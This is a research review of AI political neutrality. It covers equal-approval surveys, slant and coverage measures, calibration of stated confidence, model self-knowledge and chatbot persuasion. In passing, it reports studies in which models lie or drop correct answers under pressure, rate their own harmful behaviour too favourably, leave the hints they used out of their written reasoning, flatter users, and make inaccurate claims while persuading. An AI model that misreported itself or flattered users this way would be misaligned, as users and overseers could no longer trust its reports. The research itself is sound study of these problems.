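The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral rating as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 means the average rating was a little below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

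| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues where it was on the frontier | Share of issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
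| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |

People who disagreed about a policy often approved of the same answer. On every issue, at least one kind of answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best answers reached 0.70. Each side rated the balanced answers only 0.06 lower than arguments for its own position, and this gap nearly disappeared when participants rated fairness instead of approval.

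Grok's default answers resemble the invented answer C. Liberals and conservatives gave them almost equal scores on average, but both sides liked the balanced answers better. The scores also differed by topic, as Grok's answers on abortion did better with liberals and its answers on deportation did better with conservatives. The other four models' default answers did better with liberals overall, and GPT's had the largest gap.

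These scores describe kinds of answers more than individual ones, because each score combines replies to ten different questions. Only about 19 people rated any single reply, roughly nine or ten on each side, which is too few to show that both sides would approve of a particular answer about the minimum wage.

Approval was lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged, especially for default answers. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is revealed, which may explain the lower approval, since charged questions often reveal a belief. But the participants in PARETO had not written the questions, so a supporter of the minimum wage might have been judging a reply to an opponent's complaint, and the opponent might have rated that reply differently.

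### What people disliked

Few participants strongly disliked the balanced answers. Balanced answers had an average rating of 0.25 or less in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided arguments. Participants also explained their ratings in writing, and a language model sorted the comments by complaint.

| Complaint, among people who strongly disliked the answer | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
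|---|---|---|---|
| It was one-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| It oversimplified the issue | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| It ignored the user's view or situation | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| It was generic | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| It was unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| It created false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Of the people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided, even though it gave both sides equal space. Psychologists have often found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, a pattern known as the hostile media effect. Other participants objected to hearing the opposing case at all. One wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

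That objection was strongest on a few issues. Conservatives' approval of a balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of an argument for their own side, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Rewriting the other side's paragraph would not satisfy people who want it removed. Stray anticipated such cases and suggested that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might get only 20% approval from each side.

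### Slant, coverage and approval

In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, people compared pairs of answers and judged which way the answers leaned politically. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Because Democrats saw the slant too, the result is harder to dismiss as partisan complaint. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, those from Musk's company xAI the second most, and Google's the least. In PARETO, however, the defaults of xAI's Grok had almost no overall lean, though both the models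 and the survey question had changed between the two studies.

Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, particularly among Republicans. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. Such words can make an answer sound fairer without adding any arguments. Forum AI's experts raised the same concern about "nuanced".

A third test is whether an answer includes the views people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gave the name Overton pluralism to the ideal of including every reasonable answer, and warned that a badly chosen range of views could lead to false balance. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own views, rated how well answers from eight models represented them, and voted on one another's statements.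 Software then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found

The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. The software found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, and the other seven models covered none. Yet PARETO found a kind of answer on gun control that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Part of the difference comes from the pass mark of 4 out of 5, which corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's scale. If the two surveys' questions were interchangeable, the typical balanced answer in PARETO would count as covering neither side.

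An answer about the minimum wage could pass one of these tests and fail the others. "This is a complex issue with good arguments on both sides" has no obvious slant, but hardly anyone would find their own view in it. A long answer explaining six proposals, from abolishing the minimum wage to raising it to $30, would cover more views. But readers might approve of it less because of its length, and might see a leftward slant if four of the six were increases.

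The models' scores also differ between tests. Westwood and his co-authors ranked o4-mini as the second most slanted model, but it had the best coverage on the 15 political questions that Poole-Dayan and colleagues took from the slant study. Across the seven models in both studies, those with better coverage tended to seem more slanted, though seven models are too few to rule out chance (r = −0.41; slant scores are more negative the further a model leans towards the Democrats).

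If coverage were the only measure, a chatbot could also score higher by padding its answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support. If people hold six views and a chatbot lists eight, five of which match, its coverage is 5/6 and its validity is 5/8.

### When both sides approve of a mistake

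People on opposing sides can both approve of a wrong answer. Stray and colleagues expect each side to catch errors that favour the other, though they present this as a hypothesis for future work. For example, supporters of a higher minimum wage would object to an answer that exaggerated job losses, and opponents would object to one that minimized them. This is plausible when readers know the evidence well enough to notice such errors.

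The two sides have no reason to catch an error that favours neither, such as the wrong year for the last federal minimum wage increase. They may also share a false belief. If both thought that restaurants employed most low-paid workers, neither would object to an answer that repeated this, even if it was false. Agreement among observers, one of Douglas's senses of objectivity, has the same weakness.

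PARETO can't show how often this happens, because it used issues selected for depending on values, and nobody scored the answers for accuracy. In *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) had planned to include factual and mixed questions, and to ask participants whether the answers used good evidence.

Factual disputes still came up, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. The balanced answers gave each side equal space regardless of the evidence. GPT condensed them from one-sided arguments that it had been instructed to state as facts, so a balanced answer could say in one paragraph that an increase destroys jobs and in the next that it doesn't. Both sides might approve of such an answer, even though readers couldn't learn from it how large the effect was.

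Equal approval is a poor target when the evidence is settled. If half the parents in a survey believed vaccines cause autism, the answer both halves liked equally would probably misrepresent the science. Stray would have a chatbot give users who believe in a flat earth the best arguments for their view, which it would normally leave out, in the hope that they would find the case for a round earth more convincing. Hall is firmer, telling Harrison that some matters of fact or principle "may need to outweigh perceptions of slant".

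### People who fit neither side

PARETO sorts people separately on each issue, which is better than sorting them by party because most participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. But it still sorts them into only two sides, which can group together people who disagree. Someone who wants to abolish the minimum wage and someone who wants to raise it to $12 both oppose raising it to $15, and they could want very different things from an answer.

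An average can hide a small group's disapproval. Suppose that four-fifths of opponents rate an answer 0.75 and the remaining fifth rate it 0.30. The opponents' average is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.66, the same as for the invented answer B. The method would treat the answer as acceptable to opponents even though one in five disliked it.

Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval helps minorities in one respect, because the smaller side of a dispute counts as much as the larger one. They also suggest finding the sides by clustering people's opinions, guaranteeing a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. But in an earlier post, Stray put the practical limit at perhaps three to five groups. With five, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least 20% of the population, so it would leave out people who lost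 their jobs after a minimum-wage increase unless many others shared their view.

Some critics argue that treating two sides equally when one has more power preserves the status quo. A restaurant chain has more money and lobbyists than its dishwashers, for example, so giving both the same hearing may not be enough to be fair. Stray and colleagues answer that people also disagree about which side has more power, and that favouring either side would drive the other to a different source. This is a good reason for a general-purpose chatbot to treat both sides equally by default, but it doesn't show that the result is just.

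All three studies surveyed only Americans. PARETO's participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were mostly women, with an average age of 40. The method could work in other countries, but researchers would have to identify the relevant sides and repeat the survey. Stray gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Language models have given different answers about which country it belongs to depending on whether they were asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

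### What equal approval entitles a model to say

A developer with results like PARETO's could let its chatbot say of a short two-sided answer about the minimum wage, "Americans who support a $15 minimum and Americans who oppose it tend to find answers like this one fair." Even this claim needs evidence about the particular issue and type of answer. Four of the five models' default answers had a noticeable gap between the two sides, so the claim would not be justified for those answers in general.

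Surveying thousands of people about every new model is expensive, so companies will be tempted to have another model predict the ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its rankings usually matched people's well. But on the political questions, Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first of eight models, whereas people had ranked it seventh.

Claiming that both sides approve of an answer is more modest than claiming to have no position, which would be hard to defend if complete neutrality is impossible, as Fisher and colleagues argue. GPT-5.4's default answers had the largest liberal lean, but the balanced answers it wrote for PARETO won similar approval from both sides because it was instructed to present both cases. Without those instructions, it might give a much less balanced reply to a user who asks whether to raise the minimum wage.

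## Can models report their own confidence and leanings accurately?

When a chatbot says "I am 75% confident" or "I tend to put the incomes of low-paid workers first", it sounds more like it is reporting something it has noticed about itself than when it cites a survey by saying "supporters and opponents tend to find answers like this one fair". Calibration claims require accurate reports of confidence, and perspectival claims require accurate reports of leanings. The best models are now fairly good at stating their confidence on questions with known answers, but models are poor at describing their own tendencies.

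### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose a tester asks a model whether restaurants will employ fewer people a year from now, and it answers "No". The tester can measure the model's confidence in three ways.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its internal probabilities. A model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, so a tester can look up the probability of "No". Companies often keep these numbers from outsiders. The probabilities also apply to words rather than claims, so a model that splits its probability between "No" and "Probably not" looks less sure than it is. Models that reason in writing before they answer can look too sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that such a model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final words.

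The tester can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "probably". This works with any chatbot, and it is the only measure most users see. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ConfidenceBench* that the number may partly reflect how the tester worded the request.

Finally, the tester can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. This takes ten times as much computation and misses any mistake the model makes consistently. A model that learned the wrong year for the last federal minimum-wage increase may repeat it every time.

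A model could be calibrated on one measure of confidence and overconfident on another. Any claim to users about its calibration has to be based on the confidence it states, because that is what they will act on.

### Too sure about hard questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the chance that it was true. But when the researchers trained them to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, those predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

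A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on exam questions before post-training, but matched it less well afterwards.

Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, then gave the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within one year, they gave an average chance of 34%, though it was under 10% according to life tables.

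People are also overconfident on hard questions, and noise may explain much of this. As questions get harder, stated confidence falls less than accuracy, so overconfidence grows. Contested questions are often hard, so a model is likely to be overconfident about them even if it seems well calibrated on average across all subjects. Models that reason before answering were better calibrated on the age test, with an average error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others.

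ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said "25%" would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser.

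Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must have helped to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Some recent models report nearly the same confidence whether their answers are right or wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence range. In one set of 123 such answers, its average confidence was 98.5%, which implies about two mistakes, but it made about 21. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same set of questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

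### Rewarding honest odds

Part of the problem comes from how developers train models to reason. The model attempts a problem, and software rewards it if the answer is correct. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs the same whether the model was hesitant or certain. Damani and colleagues added a term that depends on the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

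Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty scores 0.20. The model can't gain by deliberately giving a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it, because an answer with probability p of being correct scores p² on average when the model reports its confidence honestly.

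They tried this on a small open model that answered questions from eight paragraphs of text. They had sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed.

| Training | Correct on the trained task | Calibration error on the trained task | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
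| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time would get the 0.37 in the second row by claiming certainty every time. The new reward nearly eliminated that error with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it more than halved the error, but 0.21 is still large, equivalent to saying "80%" and being right 59% of the time. The details of the reward also matter, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can exploit some of the alternatives.

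This training also requires known correct answers, and nobody has one for how California's fast-food minimum wage increase affected employment. A developer could use the majority view among economists instead, but the model would then learn to predict what economists think. "I am 75% confident that jobs were lost" would mean "there is a 75% chance that most economists would say jobs were lost".

### Forecasting against people

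Forecasts of elections and unemployment figures can be checked once the results are known. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on such questions and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records like those in Tetlock's elite groups. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. But by July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* already reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

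The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that many questions concern data series, such as interest rates, on which software has an advantage. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and wrote this before the July results, but the criticism still applies.

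The ForecastBench team noticed that when GPT-4.5's prompt included prediction-market forecasts, the model largely copied them, submitting the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions. Copied odds can be very well calibrated, but a chatbot that takes 62% from a market would be more accurate saying "the market puts it at 62%" than "I am 62% confident".

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs contests in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In the summer 2026 contest, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Subjects in the spring contest included politics, elections and the economy.

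The bots in these contests differ from ordinary chatbots. The spring winner searched several news services at once, consulted more than one model and combined the results. Metaculus also entered 65 simpler bots that all gave a model the same short prompt, and none finished in the top ten. Combining models doesn't automatically help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of several models' forecasts had about twice the Brier score (lower is better) of a human prediction market. A company therefore can't use a specialised system's record to support its chatbot's percentages, even if both run on the same model.

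The headline scores don't measure calibration separately. They are good evidence that the system gives sensible odds, because a badly overconfident forecaster would not match superforecasters. But a user who reads "70%" would still need to know how often the system's 70% forecasts come true.

### What if the minimum wage rises?

Most of these questions are about what will happen. A question about the minimum wage is conditional, because it is about what will happen if Congress raises it and how that differs from what would happen otherwise. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that models had probably improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. A better test is under way.

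A correct conditional forecast can still mislead people about cause and effect. If Congress is more likely to raise the minimum wage when the economy is strong, employment will tend to be high after an increase, even if the increase itself eliminated jobs. The institute is using a computer strategy game to test whether AI systems can separate causation from correlation. Economists can't rerun California's economy with a different minimum wage, but researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

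Good forecasters can also fail on a particular subject. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. One miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that a good general record didn't carry over to this subject. It might not carry over to labour economics either.

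There seem to be no direct tests of how well calibrated models are on disputed factual claims. No published study appears to have scored models on questions that experts had rated by how contested they were. The closest tests are in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), where an automated auditor asks a model questions such as "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" and looks for topics on which more than a third of the answers contain no hedging words.

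This audit could catch a model that states one side of the minimum-wage dispute as settled fact. But the auditor never checks whether a claim is true, so a model could pass by adding "may" to every claim. The one-third threshold is also an assumption about how a calibrated model would behave, since nobody derived it from a record of right and wrong answers.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

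People usually know they are hungry without observing themselves, while others must infer it from their expression or what they say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack.

A model can make true statements about itself without such access. Its training text may well include reports that chatbots lean left, and since most do, a model that repeated this about itself would often be right. A person who had read the same reports but never used that model would often be right too. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to check whether a model describes itself better than an informed outsider could.

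Some experiments suggest that models can report their own leanings accurately. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of particular habits, such as choosing risky gambles, without naming the habits. The models trained on risky gambles then described themselves as inclined to take risks. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's responses from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information that was not in those examples.

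Other experiments, however, suggest that models lack privileged access to their own internal states. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

Binder's models had special training, and predicting a single response is easier than describing a general tendency. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured tendencies in 12 models, such as how often each one gave up a correct answer when the user objected, lied under pressure or treated demographic groups differently. They then asked the models to predict these rates in different situations. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and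 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the questions and describes "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and describe themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

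Seeing the questions taught models about AI systems in general rather than about themselves in particular. A model's description of itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' descriptions of themselves did. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. Frontier models were no better than small ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

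On some tests the models behaved alike, so each had little to report that was specific to itself. For example, they all found much the same exam subjects hard. But they differed a great deal in how they treated demographic groups, and their self-descriptions were uninformative there too.

The models also overrated themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar bias in 24 models, which rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on average but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared nine models' descriptions of their own style with human ratings and found that the two were unrelated or inversely related on every trait except verbosity.

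### Describing a political lean

None of Blandfort and Pawar's tests concerned politics, and research comparing a model's stated political position with its measured lean is hard to find. The closest is Brookings' finding that chatbots' quiz scores did not match their even ratings of the two American parties, but a rating of the parties only indirectly describes a chatbot's own position.

A proper study would ask each model for its position on particular topics, then apply Blandfort and Pawar's controls. Suppose Grok said that it takes a harder line on migration than other chatbots. The Swedish tests support this claim, and Grok would not have got it right by describing a typical chatbot. The claim would therefore be much better evidence of self-knowledge than GPT saying that it leans slightly left. Researchers would still have to rule out that Grok had learned this from news stories about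 itself.

If models also describe their politics too favorably, they will probably claim to be more balanced than they are, since their developers train them to value balance. This is a reason to distrust "I don't take sides" more than "I lean left", although either claim could be wrong.

### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of what it can detect in itself, so Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered Claude models' internal activity directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he added a pattern that represents a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. To pass, the model had to identify the concept correctly, and it had to report noticing something before it named the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the change from its own text. The models sometimes passed.

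Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that Lindsey's results show models monitoring their own states. Every altered state in Lindsey's design was also unusual, so a model could have been detecting only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported these cases as internal tampering, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

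They also re-examined studies in which models had seemed to predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple programs that saw only the input predicted the labels about as well, so the models could have made their predictions without any access to that activity.

Better introspection might not help models report their political leanings. Lindsey uses "introspection" only for a model's access to its internal states. A tendency to favour higher pay is a pattern across thousands of conversations, and may not exist as an internal state in any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is one reason models can learn to predict single responses but not general tendencies.

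Models' explanations of particular answers are unreliable too. Researchers have planted hints in questions and found that models that used the hints mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. If a user mentions being a waiter and a chatbot recommends a $17 minimum wage, citing poverty estimates as its reason, the user's job may have influenced the recommendation just as much.

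A model's stated confidence can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. A model might arrive at 75% because the question is of a kind people often get wrong, and an outsider could reach the number the same way. A good record of past estimates, scored against the correct answers, would support the number whether or not introspection produced it.

### What a model can say on its own authority

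A model can report on what is in its context, such as its answer, the documents it found and its instructions. It can also give its own estimate of a probability. When it describes how it usually behaves, it should rely on outside tests and identify them as its source.

| Statement | Can the model vouch for it? | What should support it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have given three arguments against an increase and two for it." | Yes | The answer, which the reader can check |
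| "My instructions tell me to present both sides." | Yes, if it can see them | The system prompt |
| "I put the chance of fewer restaurant jobs next year at 20%." | Yes, as an estimate | A scored record, before anyone relies on it |
| "My 20% forecasts on employment come true about 20% of the time." | No | The record, with its dates and the model version |
| "I favour the higher-pay option in about 70% of tests." | No | Outside tests of this version |
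| "Your job did not affect my answer." | No | Repeated answers with the job changed |

When a model reports a leaning, the wording should make the source clear. "Outside testers found in October that this version favoured the higher-pay option in 70% of questions about pay" lets a user look up the figure and judge whether it might be out of date. "I care about low-paid workers" gives no source or date, and the model might produce that sentence whether or not test results supported it.

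Testers can only measure a model after it has been trained, so the developer also has to give it the results afterwards. Training the model on those results could make them inaccurate. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved. A chatbot trained to report a 70% lean might end up leaning 60% and still report 70%. Putting the figure in the system prompt avoids retraining, but the extra text could also affect the answers, so testers should measure the lean with that text in place.

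## How each claim affects the people who read it

Even an accurate statement of a chatbot's lean does little good if readers skip it, or if it only makes them trust the chatbot more for being candid. Experiments have tested some of these reactions, but most used warnings written by researchers rather than claims a model made about itself.

### Do people think machines are more objective?

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, studies the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to trust machines more than other people. In 2019, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people buy a plane ticket through either a human or a machine chat agent. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that those who believed in the heuristic were more willing to give their credit card number to the machine than to the human. The type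 of agent made no difference to the others. The study tested whether people trust machines with private data, and a machine that keeps a card number private could still give a slanted answer about the minimum wage.

*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* defines the heuristic more broadly, as automatically treating what machines produce as objective and accurate. In interviews for *When the source is a bot*, a dozen participants trusted Microsoft's Bing-Chat because they assumed machines are more objective than people. One asked, "What do I know compared to it?" The researchers did not see this with Google, where people scrolled through the results and chose among them. Another participant said it had never occurred to them to open the sources Bing-Chat listed.

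The heuristic seems to be weaker for questions of judgment. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* cites research in which people preferred a human for subjective tasks and moral decisions, and thought AI less competent to advise on society's problems. Whether to raise the minimum wage is partly such a question. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, found that attributing news to AI mostly had no effect on its credibility or had effects that depended on conditions such as the topic.

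Evidence on politics is mixed. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people saw chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resisted opposing views less. But by the end of that year, Americans had begun to divide over whether chatbots were biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, even without a warning about bias, though most people had no strong opinion yet.

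### Influence without instructions to persuade

In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, and another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. The study took place during the 2024 campaign, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Before and after five exchanges with a model, each voter divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the people who only wrote, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

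The study's most striking figure is that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. For this figure, anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points counted as that candidate's voter, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. About 24% of the voters who started at exactly 50 moved to Biden's side. The change in average points better measures how much opinions moved.

All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, but the most slanted one was not always the most persuasive. Llama 3 favoured him most strongly but moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, while GPT-4 favoured him least and moved them by 3.3. Among neutral voters, Llama 3 had the largest effect and GPT-4 had no significant effect. Some Trump supporters complained of an obvious left-wing slant. One participant who found the AI's criticisms of Biden valid said it "wasn't biased".

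Potter and colleagues could not establish whether the models' lean or something else about the conversations caused the change. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) connect influence to lean more directly. They measured models' positions and found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. A developer therefore can't assume that its chatbot has no political influence just because nobody asked it to persuade.

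### Persuasion and accuracy

Larger experiments had the models argue for one side. David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so this knowledge doesn't make people immune to persuasion.

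The researchers had told the chatbots to be fact-based. Even so, those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. Models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change.

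The information was often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

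However, the false claims don't seem to have changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible. Ten figures about restaurant jobs may persuade someone more than two, even if three of the ten are wrong. This is still a problem for readers, who seem not to have noticed the errors or not to have minded them.

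Human persuaders have trouble producing facts that quickly, which may help explain the result reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### Does a neutral manner lower people's guard?

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about the neutrality claim, because no chatbot in them told people that its answer favoured neither side. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* cites, for example, a study in which readers found a message less credible when it was evaluative than when it was neutral, whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A flat, encyclopedic tone may therefore make an answer seem more credible without making it more accurate.

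A polite tone can also hide disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots posed as members of the participant's own party or the other party, then agreed or disagreed with the participant's views. Most participants could tell afterwards whether the chatbot had agreed with them. They were less accurate when it disagreed, especially if it shared their party, and the researchers suggest its respectful tone may be why. Someone who misses open disagreement would probably also miss a slight political bias in an answer about wages.

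People may also mistake a chatbot's agreement for neutrality. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studied chatbots that flatter their users, searched participants' comments for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased. In one example, a participant called the response "validating" and described its perspective as objective. The conversations were about whether users were in the right in personal situations, not about politics. But a restaurant owner told by a chatbot that a higher minimum wage would ruin small businesses might likewise think it was being fair.

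If people trust a source partly because it seems neutral, accusing it of bias should reduce its influence. Researchers have tested this several times.

### Telling people about a lean

The simplest disclosure is that an AI wrote the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, others saw one crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far the message changed readers' views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. An AI label discloses much less than a perspectival claim,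 though, because it doesn't indicate which way the message might lean.

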